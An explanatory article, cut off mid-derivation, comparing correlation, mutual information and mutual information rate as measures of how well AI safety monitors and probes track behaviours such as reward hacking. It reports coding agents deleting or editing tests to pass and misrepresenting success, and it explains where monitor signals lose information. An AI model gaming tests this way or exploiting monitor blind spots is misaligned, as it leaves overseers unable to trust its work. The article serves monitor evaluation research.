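# Mutual information rate and correlation as measures of what safety monitor signals reveal about AI behaviour

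## Monitor scores, behaviour labels and two measures of dependence

A safety monitor reads an AI model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity and scores it for some behaviour of concern, such as deception, sabotage or cheating on a test. Developers use the scores to decide which runs a person should look at, which to stop and sometimes which behaviour to penalise in training. These decisions depend on how closely the score tracks the behaviour. Correlation, the simplest measure of this, captures straight-line relations. Mutual information, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, captures dependence of any shape, and its extension to sequences, the mutual information rate, also counts dependence spread over time. The rate is harder to estimate; one method, Lempel-Ziv parsing, comes from file compression. No published study seems to have applied the rate to AI monitors, so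 the case for using it rests on mathematics and on results from other fields.

AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models to monitor other AI systems during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that a monitor can work from an agent's actions, outputs, neural activations and chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. OpenAI also points out that good prediction requires both a capable monitor and an agent whose activity contains information about the behaviour being predicted. A weak relation between score and behaviour can therefore result from a poor monitor or from an agent whose activity reveals little.

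A probe is a monitor made by training a small classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Probing began as a diagnostic way to find out what a simple linear readout could recover from a model's internal states, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and only later became a safety tool. Probes are appealing largely because they need little extra compute, since the model computes its activations anyway. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception, probes beat every text monitor that saw only the agent's actions, at a fraction of the price.

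### A coding agent that edits its own tests

A coding agent gets a programming problem and some tests, writes code, runs the tests and revises. It can turn a failing test run into a passing one by fixing the code or by deleting the test that exposes the bug. Deleting the test is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked on competition problems for up to three turns each. In one version, the agent could rewrite the test file as well as its own solution. At each token (a word or part of a word), the main probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal state from two layers. The monitor score is the average of the eight highest sums so far in the turn, so it can change while the agent is still writing.

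The behaviour label records whether the agent really cheated, so it has to come from a source other than the monitor score. A second model, GPT-5.4, compared the original tests with the final ones, read the final code and the execution results, and judged whether the files contained a shortcut. Hidden tests then showed whether the shortcut had let incorrect code pass the visible tests. The probe received neither GPT-5.4's verdict nor the hidden test results as input.

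The experimenter chooses which property the label records, as *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) notes, and how finely it divides a run. Jiang and colleagues label whole runs. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) marks the exact step at which a coding agent goes wrong, in 9,429 generated transcripts, but its six categories, which include data theft and destructive actions, leave out cheating on tests. The running example combines the two approaches. An agent works in steps, and each step has a score and a label for whether the agent cheated in that step.

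Good labels are scarce. METR released *MALT* (2025), a set of 10,919 labelled agent transcripts, because the lack of public data left few ways to measure how accurate monitors were. Detection errors also affect other measurements. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had run in the same set-up. Its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating attempts.

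### Dependence, strength and use

With a score and a label for every step, an evaluator can ask whether the score depends on the behaviour, how strong the dependence is, and whether a monitor can act on it. People often conflate these questions, but answering one doesn't always answer the others.

Two variables are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. Otherwise they are dependent, whatever the direction of the relationship. Jiang and colleagues trained some probes only on successful shortcuts, then tested whether they could detect all shortcut attempts, including failed ones. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of these probes averaged 0.133 among runs on the same problem. It is worse than chance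 as a monitor for attempts because it usually ranks cheating below honest work. But its score still depends on the behaviour, and reversing the sign of the score would give an AUROC of 0.867.

Correlation and mutual information measure the strength of the dependence between a monitor's scores and behaviour labels on different scales. A monitor's usefulness also depends on other things, especially timing and false alarms. Felicia and colleagues tested a guardrail with 847 hand-written patterns that caught 86% of the runs in which an agent went rogue. More than three quarters of its alerts fired on harmless code before anything had happened, which makes it a poor basis for stopping an agent at the right moment. *Telling FIBS* reports good results but warns that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments. A score too weak to justify stopping an agent may still be good enough for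 choosing which runs to examine more closely. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends probes for roughly that job, as a first filter that uses little compute and passes flagged cases on to more compute-intensive analysis.

### The two measures

Write X for the score and Y for the label, with Y = 1 for a step that cheated and Y = 0 for one that did not. Pearson's correlation coefficient compares how far the two vary together with how much each varies alone:

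r = cov(X,Y) / (σ_X σ_Y)

The covariance, cov(X,Y), is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means, and σ_X and σ_Y are their standard deviations. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, and at either extreme all the points lie on a sloping straight line. When the coefficient is 0, no sloping line predicts Y better than a flat one.

The correlation coefficient between two variables that take only the values 0 and 1 is called the phi coefficient. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) used it to relate coding agents' behaviour, rather than monitor scores, to whether they passed their tests. Tampering with the tests was found in 3.69% of runs. Those runs passed 12.7 percentage points less often than the average run, yet the phi coefficient was only −0.051. The coefficient can be close to zero despite a sizeable gap in pass rates when one group contains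 very few runs.

Mutual information starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a variable is its average uncertainty in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) explains entropy in terms of surprisal. An event of probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p, so rarer events have higher surprisal, and entropy is the average surprisal. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. *Mutual information* (Latham and Roudi, 2009) gives a more practical interpretation of entropy as roughly the number of yes/no questions that a good guesser needs, on average, to find the value.

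Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is in hand. Mutual information is the difference that X has made:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair, treated as one variable. If score and label are independent, the uncertainty of the pair equals the sum of their separate uncertainties, and the difference is zero. Otherwise the pair is less uncertain than the sum, and the difference is the information they share. The measure is symmetric, so on average knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the score as much as knowing the score reduces uncertainty about the label.

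Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, whereas correlation can be zero even when they depend on each other.

### One table by hand

Suppose a monitor applies a threshold to its score to produce a flag, and an agent cheats in 100 of its 10,000 steps. The counts are invented.

| | Step cheated | Step did not cheat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
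| Not flagged | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Let X now stand for the flag. Its mean is 0.02, the label's mean is 0.01, and both equal 1 in a fraction 0.008 of steps. For variables that are 0 or 1, the covariance is that joint fraction minus the product of the means, 0.008 − 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0078. The standard deviation of such a variable with mean p is √(p(1 − p)), which gives 0.14 for the flag and 0.0995 for the label. So

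r = 0.0078 / (0.14 × 0.0995) = 0.56

The mutual information takes three entropies:

H(X) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 = 0.1414 bits

H(Y) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 = 0.0808 bits

H(X,Y) = 0.0557 + 0.0766 + 0.0179 + 0.0314 = 0.1816 bits

The four terms in the last line belong to the four cells of the table, in reading order, each being −p log₂ p for that cell's share of the steps. Then

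I(X;Y) = 0.1414 + 0.0808 − 0.1816 = 0.0406 bits

The mutual information of 0.04 bits looks small beside the correlation of 0.56 because the label has only 0.0808 bits of uncertainty. The flag removes half of that uncertainty. If flags and labels were independent, we would expect about 2 of the 100 cheating steps to be flagged, but the table shows 80.

The reduction in uncertainty comes from the 9,800 steps without a flag, where the chance of cheating drops from 1% to 0.2%. A flag raises that chance to 40%, which leaves an evaluator much less certain about the flagged step than before (0.97 bits of uncertainty, against 0.08). Conditional entropy is an average over all steps, so the many unflagged steps outweigh the few flagged ones.

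The calculation treats the counts as exact probabilities and each step as a separate draw, so it leaves out anything that earlier steps reveal about later ones. It also uses the monitor's flag, not the score behind it. Latham and Roudi describe the data processing inequality, by which nothing computed from a variable can carry more information about a third quantity than the variable itself. Thresholding a score can lose a good deal of information. In Benish's hypothetical medical test, 20% of people are sick, and the results for sick and healthy people follow bell curves centred one standard deviation apart. The full result carries 0.106 bits about the illness, and the best single cutoff keeps 0.071, about a third less. A monitor's raw score may similarly carry more information than its flags.

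### The ceiling that a rare behaviour sets

A score cannot remove more uncertainty about the label than there was, so I(X;Y) can never exceed H(Y). When the AI cheats on 1% of steps, the maximum is 0.081 bits per step, which a perfect monitor reaches.

Medical researchers have measured tests in bits since a 1971 paper by Good and Card, which *Fifty years of Shannon information theory* takes to be the first to do so. In computer security, Gu, Fogla and colleagues observed in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* that attacks make up so little of network traffic that the entropy of the true labels is close to zero. They therefore divided the mutual information by that entropy, which gives a ratio between 0 and 1. The ratio is 0.50 for the table above. False alarms affect it strongly when attacks are rare. With one attack per 100,000 events, a 10% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, Gu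 and colleagues get a ratio of 0.14. Cutting the miss rate to 1% raises it to 0.18, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% raises it to 0.31.

For AI agents, the base rate, the share of cases in which the behaviour occurs, varies widely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) ran 13 models on the same tasks and found exploit rates from 0% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). At 0% the label never varies, so its entropy is zero and no score can carry information about it. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in 0.9% of runs under a neutral prompt, and had to write prompts that permitted shortcuts to get enough for their study.

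| Cases with the behaviour | Source of the rate | Ceiling (bits per case) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | Jiang and colleagues, neutral prompt | 0.074 |
| 1% | Worked example above | 0.081 |
| 2% | Transluce, severe misrepresentation of success | 0.14 |
| 8.1% | Felicia and colleagues, test set | 0.41 |
| 13.9% | Thaman, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.58 |
| 19.6% | Jiang and colleagues, test set with prompts that permit shortcuts | 0.71 |
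| 50% | Evenly balanced data | 1 |

The ceiling falls again as a behaviour's frequency rises above 50%, because a behaviour that nearly always occurs is as easy to guess as one that rarely does. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. At that frequency, the ceiling is 0.72 bits.

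Mutual information values from datasets with different base rates are therefore not directly comparable. A perfect monitor would provide 0.71 bits per run on Jiang and colleagues' test set but only 0.074 on their neutral runs, almost ten times less, even though it is perfect on both. Benish shows that AUROC does not depend on the base rate. Reports of a monitor's mutual information should also give the label's entropy.

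## What correlation captures and what it misses

Covariance can miss a relation between score and label because it averages products that can differ in sign. Each step's product multiplies the score's deviation from its average by the label's deviation from its own, so it is positive when both lie on the same side of their averages and negative when they lie on opposite sides. If higher scores go with cheating in one part of the range and with honest work in another, the products can cancel. The square of Pearson's coefficient is the share of the label's variance that the best straight-line fit to the score accounts for.

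With a yes/no label the formula becomes very simple. Let p be the fraction of steps in which the agent cheats, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores in cheating and honest steps. Then

cov(X,Y) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

r = (m₁ − m₀) √(p(1 − p)) / σ_X

For a given base rate of cheating, the correlation coefficient r depends only on the gap between the average scores in cheating and honest steps and on the overall spread of the scores. If the two averages are equal, r is zero, even if the distributions are otherwise completely different.

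### A score that is extreme in both directions

Suppose a score is −1, 0 or 1, each in a third of an agent's steps, and the agent cheats exactly when the score is not 0. A probe could produce this pattern if two kinds of cheating shifted the model's internal state in opposite directions from where it is during honest work.

Anyone who knew the pattern could determine the label from the score. But the average score is 0 in both cheating and honest steps, so the correlation is 0.

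Spearman's rank correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to the ranks of the values, does no better. It can detect curved relations as long as they only rise or only fall. Here the cheating steps fill the bottom and top ranks in equal numbers, so their average rank equals that of the honest steps and the coefficient is zero. The AUROC is 0.5 because a random cheating step has an even chance of scoring above a random honest step. With a yes/no label, Spearman's coefficient is zero exactly when the AUROC is 0.5, since both depend on the difference in average rank between the two groups.

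The mutual information is as high as it can be:

H(Y) = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits

H(Y|X) = 0

I(X;Y) = 0.918 bits

The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of cheating steps caught against the share of honest steps flagged as the threshold falls. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above 1 and the monitor flags nothing. A threshold of 1 flags half the cheating steps and no honest ones, so the curve rises vertically to the halfway point. Lowering the threshold to 0 adds all the honest steps but no more cheating ones, so the curve runs flat to the right-hand edge. At −1 the monitor also flags the remaining cheating steps, and the curve rises to the top. The area under the curve is 0.5, the same as for a monitor that guesses at random, even though a random monitor has no threshold that catches half the cheating steps without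 false alarms.

If an evaluator flags only scores of 1, the flag and the label have a phi coefficient of 0.5 and mutual information of 0.252 bits. The raw score is uncorrelated with the label, so thresholding introduces a correlation, but it also loses nearly three quarters of the score's information about the label. Flagging both extremes would keep all of that information.

The exact zero depends on the two extremes being equally common. If half the steps scored 1, a sixth scored −1 and a third still scored 0, r would be 0.32 and the AUROC 0.75, while the mutual information would still be 0.918 bits. Correlation can therefore understate the dependence even when it isn't zero. The cancellation can also occur when the behaviour is rare. If each extreme made up 0.5% of steps and 0 the rest, r would be 0, but the score would provide the full 0.081 bits possible for a behaviour that occurs in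 1% of steps.

Statisticians have long known that the overall correlation between x and y can be zero even when y depends entirely on x. Smith (2015), in *A Mutual Information Approach to Calculating Nonlinearity*, describes an early example with a cosine wave. Smith also plots four noisy relations, a rising line, a falling line, a sine wave and a bell shape, that all have the same mutual information of 1.90 bits.

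Squaring a number erases its sign, so it has the same effect as the three-value example. Duarte Queirós (2008), in *On a comparative study between dependence scales*, iterates the rule x_{t+1} = 1 − 2x_t², in which each value completely determines the next. The correlation between the sequence and a shifted copy of itself is zero at every lag, but his estimate of the mutual information stayed above the noise level until a lag of 15 steps.

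### Where the coefficient is enough

For jointly Gaussian variables, correlation is all there is to know about the dependence. Two variables are jointly Gaussian when every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. The entropy of a bell curve with variance σ² is ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Knowing X moves the centre of Y's curve and cuts its variance to σ²(1 − r²), whatever value X has. Subtracting the remaining entropy from the original gives

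I(X;Y) = ½ log₂(2πeσ²) − ½ log₂(2πeσ²(1 − r²)) = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

The formula gives 0.007 bits at r = 0.1, 0.21 bits at r = 0.5 and 1.20 bits at r = 0.9. A fivefold increase in r, from 0.1 to 0.5, multiplies the information by nearly 30. The information grows without limit as r approaches 1, because a continuous variable can carry any number of bits. A yes/no label is never Gaussian, so the formula suits comparisons such as those between two monitors' scores, or between a score and a graded measure of severity.

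Two variables can each follow a bell curve without being jointly Gaussian, and correlation can then miss how they depend on each other. For example, if X follows a bell curve centred on zero and Y is X with its sign flipped at random half the time, Y follows the same bell curve and r is 0, yet X and Y always have the same size. Real data can show a milder version of this. Duarte Queirós examined 4,635 days of temperature records from Rio de Janeiro, in which the fluctuations around the climatological norm fitted a bell curve very well. The correlation between days faded into noise at a separation of 35 days, but the mutual information did so only at 61 days.

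Foster and Grassberger (2010) show in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* that when the data are not jointly Gaussian, the formula still gives a minimum for the mutual information if each variable separately follows a bell curve. Without some condition on the separate distributions, there is no useful minimum, contrary to a proof that Grassberger co-wrote in 2004. Their counterexample puts 99% of the data at one point, (1,1), and the other 1% in a small round cloud at the origin, inside which the two variables are independent. As the cloud shrinks, the correlation approaches 1. But the mutual information can't exceed 0.081 bits, the same ceiling as for a 1% behaviour, because one variable reveals only whether a case belongs to the cloud. Smith's claim that correlation can underestimate dependence but not overestimate it therefore seems to need an exception for outliers.

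Foster and Grassberger advise replacing values with ranks. For continuous variables, this leaves the mutual information unchanged and turns Pearson's coefficient into Spearman's, which does guarantee a minimum amount of mutual information. For example, a Spearman coefficient of 0.52 guarantees at least 0.22 bits. Ranking also keeps the correlation from depending on the arbitrary scale a monitor uses to report its score. Converting a probe's raw output to a probability with a strictly increasing function will usually change Pearson's coefficient, but not Spearman's coefficient, the AUROC or the mutual information.

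They tested the bound on measurements of 12,600 gene sites in human immune cells under 336 conditions, comparing the cancer gene BCL6 with all the others. Most pairs had more mutual information than the minimum implied by their Spearman coefficient. Two genes had coefficients below 0.1 in absolute value but estimated mutual information above 0.3 nats (0.43 bits), at least 60 times that minimum. The plots suggested that the sample mixed two populations of cells with very different properties. These two pairs were the most extreme of 12,599, and the estimates for some other pairs fell below the theoretical minimum, so the estimates clearly contained errors. Still, mixing populations is an ordinary way for strongly dependent variables to have a weak correlation, and runs from different tasks or prompts could form a similar mixture.

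### A yes/no flag against a yes/no label

Zero correlation implies independence for jointly normal variables, and a short proof shows that it also does for two variables that each take only two values. Statistics teachers usually warn that the implication holds only in the jointly normal case, and *Introducing the discussion paper by Székely and Rizzo* (2010) repeats this warning.

Let p_X be the fraction of steps that a monitor flags, p_Y the fraction in which the agent cheats, and p₁₁ the fraction with both. As in the worked example,

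cov(X,Y) = p₁₁ − p_X p_Y

If the covariance is zero, p₁₁ = p_X p_Y. Subtraction then gives the other three cells of the table:

- flagged but honest: p_X − p₁₁ = p_X(1 − p_Y)
- cheating but not flagged: p_Y − p₁₁ = (1 − p_X)p_Y
- neither: 1 − p_X − p_Y + p₁₁ = (1 − p_X)(1 − p_Y)

Every cell is the product of its row and column fractions, so the two variables are independent. The result also holds for variables that take two values other than 0 and 1, because changing the values only shifts and rescales the variables.

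The theorem holds because, once the row and column totals are fixed, a single number describes the whole departure from independence. *Correlation Distance and Bounds for Mutual Information* (Hall, 2013) uses this fact to derive a minimum for the mutual information of two-valued variables. In the previous section's 10,000-step table, independence would give 2 flagged cheating steps, 198 flagged honest steps, 98 missed cheating steps and 9,702 unflagged honest steps. The actual counts are 80, 120, 20 and 9,780. Each differs from its expected value by 78 steps, and 78 divided by 10,000 is the covariance, 0.0078.

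If a binary flag and a binary label for the same step are uncorrelated, they are independent, though the flag may still depend on labels from other steps.

With both totals fixed, the mutual information also rises as the covariance moves away from zero in either direction. Its rate of change is log₂(p₁₁p₀₀ / p₁₀p₀₁), where p₀₀, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the other three cells. This has the same sign as the covariance. So if two monitors flag the same number of steps on the same data and both correlations are positive, correlation and mutual information rank the monitors the same way.

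There is an upper limit as well. Mutual information is a measure of how far the real table lies from the table that independence would give. The chi-square divergence is another such measure: it squares each cell's gap, divides by the value expected under independence, and adds up the results. *Two-Moment Inequalities for Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information* (2017) gives the general inequality between them. For a two-by-two table the chi-square divergence equals φ², the square of the phi coefficient, so

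I(X;Y) ≤ log₂(1 + φ²)

If a monitor signal and a behaviour have a phi coefficient of 0.1, the signal can give at most 0.014 bits of information about the behaviour. That is a small amount, but it could be a sizeable fraction of the maximum possible for a rare behaviour.

When the dependence is weak there is a handy approximation. *On Relations Between the Relative entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications* (2020) covers the limit in which two distributions approach each other and the relative entropy, of which mutual information is a case, tends to half the chi-square divergence. In bits,

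I(X;Y) ≈ φ² / (2 ln 2)

For two variables that are each 1 half the time, with φ = 0.1, the exact value and the approximation are both 0.0072 bits. The Qwen Team's coefficient of −0.051 between tampering with tests and passing them corresponds to about 0.002 bits. But dependence is weak enough for the approximation only when every cell is close to its expected value, which a moderate φ doesn't guarantee. In the 10,000-step table, where one cell holds 40 times its expected count, the approximation gives 0.226 bits, more than five times the true value of 0.041.

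Smith reports that Li's work on symbol sequences leads to the same squared relation for binary sequences. There is no general relation between mutual information and correlation for sequences with more than two symbols. With three symbols, zero correlation does not always mean independence.

*Measuring correlations in symbol sequences* (Herzel and Große, 1995) explains this by counting free parameters. The dependence between two positions in a sequence over k symbols has (k − 1)² of them, which is one for two symbols, four for three, and nine for the four letters of DNA. Autocorrelation cannot determine all of them. By the same counting, the dependence between a three-valued score and a yes/no label has (3 − 1)(2 − 1) = 2 free parameters, and with a score cut into ten bands it would have nine. Correlation measures one combination of these parameters, which happens to be zero in the three-value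 example.

Herzel and Große address this by using a set of correlation functions. An evaluator can similarly create a yes/no variable for each value of the score and correlate each variable with the label. In the three-value example, the variable for "the score is 0" has a correlation of −1 with cheating. If all these correlations are zero, the score and the label are independent by the binary theorem.

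### A disputed result on binary channels

Neuroscientists often record a nerve cell's activity as 1 for a spike in a short time slot and 0 for no spike. Pregowska, Szczepanski and Wajnryb (2015), in *Mutual information against correlations in binary communication channels*, argue that mutual information and correlation can behave in completely different ways even for binary signals. They also prove the binary theorem, that one measure is zero exactly when the other is, so their claim concerns only sizes and trends. *Correlation function and mutual information* (2010) had reached the opposite conclusion from numerical scans over the joint probabilities of two binary variables, in which the two measures rose and fell together.

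Pregowska and colleagues present three families of two-by-two tables, each with a parameter α. For each family they plot Pearson's coefficient, the mutual information relative to the average of the two entropies, and a spike-train coefficient that divides the covariance by the product of the two firing rates. They print the tables, so readers can repeat the calculations.

Their most striking case is the third family at α = 0. The input fires 10% of the time, the output fires 85% of the time, and both fire together 5% of the time. They report a relative mutual information of 0.1, "visibly larger than zero", beside a Pearson coefficient of −0.03. The first figure is right, and corresponds to 0.057 bits. The second is not:

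cov(X,Y) = 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.85 = −0.035

r = −0.035 / (0.3 × 0.357) = −0.33

The printed value is close to the covariance, so perhaps it was never divided by the standard deviations. In any case, −0.03 is impossible for this table, because a coefficient that close to zero allows at most 0.0013 bits of mutual information, about a fortieth of what the table contains. As α increases, the correlation rises through zero at about α = 0.039, the same point as the dip that Pregowska and colleagues notice in the mutual information.

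The paper's description of the first family has a similar problem. It calls both correlation coefficients "practically constant" while the mutual information grows. The spike-train coefficient is constant at exactly 0.5, but Pearson's coefficient rises from 0.29 to 0.50 as the mutual information goes from 0.060 to 0.252 bits.

In the second family, Pearson's coefficient and the mutual information both reach zero at α = 0.1 and approach zero again as α nears 0.35. The spike-train coefficient stays large there, at about −0.33, because the input fires very rarely and the coefficient divides a tiny covariance by a tiny firing rate.

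A narrower claim still holds, that the two measures are not interchangeable when base rates differ. The first family at α = 0 has a correlation of 0.29 and 0.060 bits of mutual information, while the 10,000-step monitor table has a higher correlation, 0.56, but less mutual information, 0.041 bits. Pregowska and colleagues are also right that the spike-train coefficient can diverge from mutual information. But their examples do not include a binary channel with high mutual information and almost no correlation, and the bound above rules one out. They attribute the difference to the structure and patterns of the signals, but each of their tables describes a single time slot, which has no patterns over time.

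### Coefficients built for nonlinear dependence

Mutual information is hard to estimate from data. With continuous scores, an evaluator has to choose bins or some other method, and small samples tend to make the estimate too high. *Mutual information for examining correlations in DNA* uses Li's correction to calculate an excess of about 0.002 for a gene of 1,750 symbols, roughly a tenth of the estimate. Statisticians have developed several other measures that are zero only when the variables are independent.

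*Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) introduced distance correlation. To compute it, an evaluator records how far apart the scores are, and how far apart the labels are, for every pair of steps. The evaluator then adjusts each table of distances so that its rows and columns average zero, multiplies the two tables entry by entry, and averages the products. Rescaling gives a number between 0 and 1, which is zero only if the variables are independent, as long as their averages are finite. In the three-value example it is 0.56. In simulations by Székely and colleagues, the test did better than classical ones on relations that both rise and fall, and nearly as well on Gaussian data. It also works on vectors, so an evaluator could apply it to a model's raw activations as well as to a single score. The drawback is the number of pairs,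 which is about 50 million for 10,000 steps.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is based on the fact that two variables are independent if no function of one correlates with any function of the other. In the three-value example, squaring the score reveals the relation. HSIC uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two values are, to cover a huge family of functions at once. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) notes that a linear kernel detects only linear relations, while Gaussian and Laplace kernels detect any dependence, given enough data. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) calls HSIC easy to estimate, unlike mutual information, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

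HSIC is also slow to compute on large datasets because its standard estimators compare all pairs of data points. Kalinke and Szabó (2023) offer a faster approximation in *Nyström M-Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*. Testing whether a value is larger than chance would produce adds more computation, since it usually means recomputing the measure on many shuffled copies of the data (*Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing*, 2016). The value also depends on the kernel, so it's hard to say what counts as large.

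Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, proposed something much simpler. Sort the n cases by X, write down the ranks r₁, r₂, … of the Y values in that order, and see how much the rank jumps from one case to the next. Without ties, the coefficient is

ξ = 1 − 3 Σ |r_{i+1} − r_i| / (n² − 1)

If Y follows X closely, neighbouring cases have similar ranks and the sum is small. As the number of cases grows, the coefficient approaches 0 only if X and Y are independent, and 1 only if Y is a function of X. Its value depends on which variable is being predicted. In the three-value example, the version for tied data gives 1 for predicting the label from the score but 0.25 for predicting the score from the label, because a cheating step could have either extreme score.

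Chatterjee's correlation coefficient takes little more than a sort to compute, but an independence test based on it can miss strong relations. Bücher and Dette (2024), in *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient*, prove that the test detects certain relations whose true coefficient is 1 no more often than it raises false alarms. A function can jump so rapidly that its graph is almost indistinguishable from independent data. Zhang (2023), in *On relationships between Chatterjee's and Spearman's correlation coefficients*, suggests combining the two coefficients in one test, because they can differ a great deal when variables are dependent.

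| Measure | Value in the three-value example | Does the chance value guarantee independence? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0 | Only in special cases (jointly Gaussian, two-valued) | Very little |
| Spearman's correlation | 0 | Not in general | A sort |
| AUROC | 0.5 | Not in general | A sort |
| Distance correlation | 0.56 | Yes | All pairs of cases |
| HSIC | Above 0, size depends on the kernel | Yes, with a suitable kernel | All pairs of cases, and a choice of kernel |
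| Chatterjee's coefficient | 1 (0.25 in reverse) | Yes | A sort, and weak tests for some relations |
| Mutual information | 0.918 bits | Yes | Difficult estimation for continuous scores |

In a finite sample, nearly all of these measures will differ a little from their chance values even when score and label are independent. Shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the measure each time shows how large a value chance alone produces. But shuffling labels between individual steps treats the steps as interchangeable, and steps from the same run often aren't, because an agent that has just edited a test may well go on editing it.

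## Mutual information rate: dependence spread over time

Every calculation so far has paired a score with the label of the same step, which can give wrong results when steps depend on their neighbours. If an agent cheats for many steps in a row, most of what the score reveals at each step was already clear from earlier steps, so adding up the information from each step counts it repeatedly. A same-step measure can also miss the relation completely, for example if the score reacts late or if only a pattern across several steps reveals the cheating. For both reasons, Reinhardt, Tjalma and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Rate*, reject same-time mutual information as a measure of how much one signal transmits to another. The mutual information rate compares whole sequences.

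### New information per step

The rate builds on the entropy rate of a single sequence. Treat the first L values as one variable, take its entropy, and divide by L. The entropy rate is the limit as the block grows:

h(X) = lim H(X₁, …, X_L) / L

For a stationary sequence, the entropy rate equals the limit, as L grows, of H(X_L | X₁, …, X_{L−1}), the uncertainty about the next value given the earlier ones. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) describes it as the randomness that persists however long the blocks become. Fair coin flips have an entropy rate of 1 bit per flip. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has a rate of zero, because the first value determines all the others.

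Suppose an agent still cheats in 1% of its steps, but in bursts. After a cheating step it cheats again 90% of the time, and after an honest step it starts cheating about 0.1% of the time. If only the previous step matters, the remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits after a cheating step and 0.0115 bits after an honest one, so

h(Y) = 0.01 × 0.469 + 0.99 × 0.0115 = 0.016 bits

That is a fifth of the 0.081 bits for a single step considered alone. Anyone who overlooked the bursts would think the agent five times as unpredictable as it is. Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, show that, in general, regularities an observer misses look like randomness.

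The mutual information rate applies the same limit to the information that two sequences share:

i(X;Y) = lim I(X₁, …, X_L ; Y₁, …, Y_L) / L = h(X) + h(Y) − h(X,Y)

Here h(X,Y) is the entropy rate of the sequence of pairs, and the mutual information rate is measured in bits per step. *Mutual Information Rate and Bounds for It* (Baptista, Rubinger and colleagues, 2012) traces the mutual information rate to Shannon, who called it a "rate of actual transmission".

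The mutual information rate cannot exceed h(Y), which is lower when behaviour comes in bursts. For the bursty agent, a perfect monitor has a same-step mutual information of 0.081 bits but a rate of only 0.016 bits, because most of its verdicts repeat the previous one.

### Stationarity and ergodicity

A sequence is stationary if the probability of any block of values is the same wherever the block starts. Stationarity guarantees that the limits exist. Agent runs are probably only roughly stationary, since an agent may be more likely to cheat after its tests have failed several times.

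Ergodicity means that one sufficiently long record shows the statistics of the whole process, so an evaluator can estimate the rate from that record. If half of all agents never cheat and the other half cheat in a random half of their steps, the process is stationary but not ergodic, because no single agent's record shows both types.

If each agent has a monitor score that correctly identifies its type and never changes, the score and labels share 1 bit in total, however long the record is. Dividing that bit by a growing number of steps gives a mutual information rate of zero in the limit, even though the score reveals the agent's type, which an evaluator would want to know. *Mutual information in time-varying biochemical systems* (2010) warns that short records may contain additional information that the rate leaves out. The coding agents that Jiang and colleagues studied worked for at most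 three turns, and for runs that short, the total information per run may be the better measure.

### When every step is a separate draw

If each pair of score and label is an independent draw from the same distribution, the entropy of a block is L times the entropy of one step. This holds for the scores, for the labels and for the pairs, so

I(X₁, …, X_L ; Y₁, …, Y_L) = L × I(X₁;Y₁)

Dividing by L gives the ordinary mutual information. The rate for the 10,000-step table is therefore 0.041 bits per step, if its steps are separate draws.

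Baptista and colleagues use this fact as a shortcut for systems whose behaviour soon stops depending on their past. They find how long this takes, treat observations that far apart as independent, and divide the ordinary mutual information by that time. The shortcut misses whatever the two sequences share across the steps in between, which can be all the information they share.

### A copy that arrives one step late

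Let X be a sequence of fair coin flips and let Y(t) = X(t−1), so that Y repeats X one step late. X(t) and Y(t) are then different flips, so their correlation and mutual information are both zero. The shortcut would also give zero.

Shifting one sequence by a step reveals the link, since the correlation between X(t−1) and Y(t) is 1. The rate reveals it without any shifting. A block of L steps has L bits of entropy in X and L bits in Y. Together they have only L + 1, because the X values determine every Y value except the first. So

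I = L + L − (L + 1) = L − 1 bits

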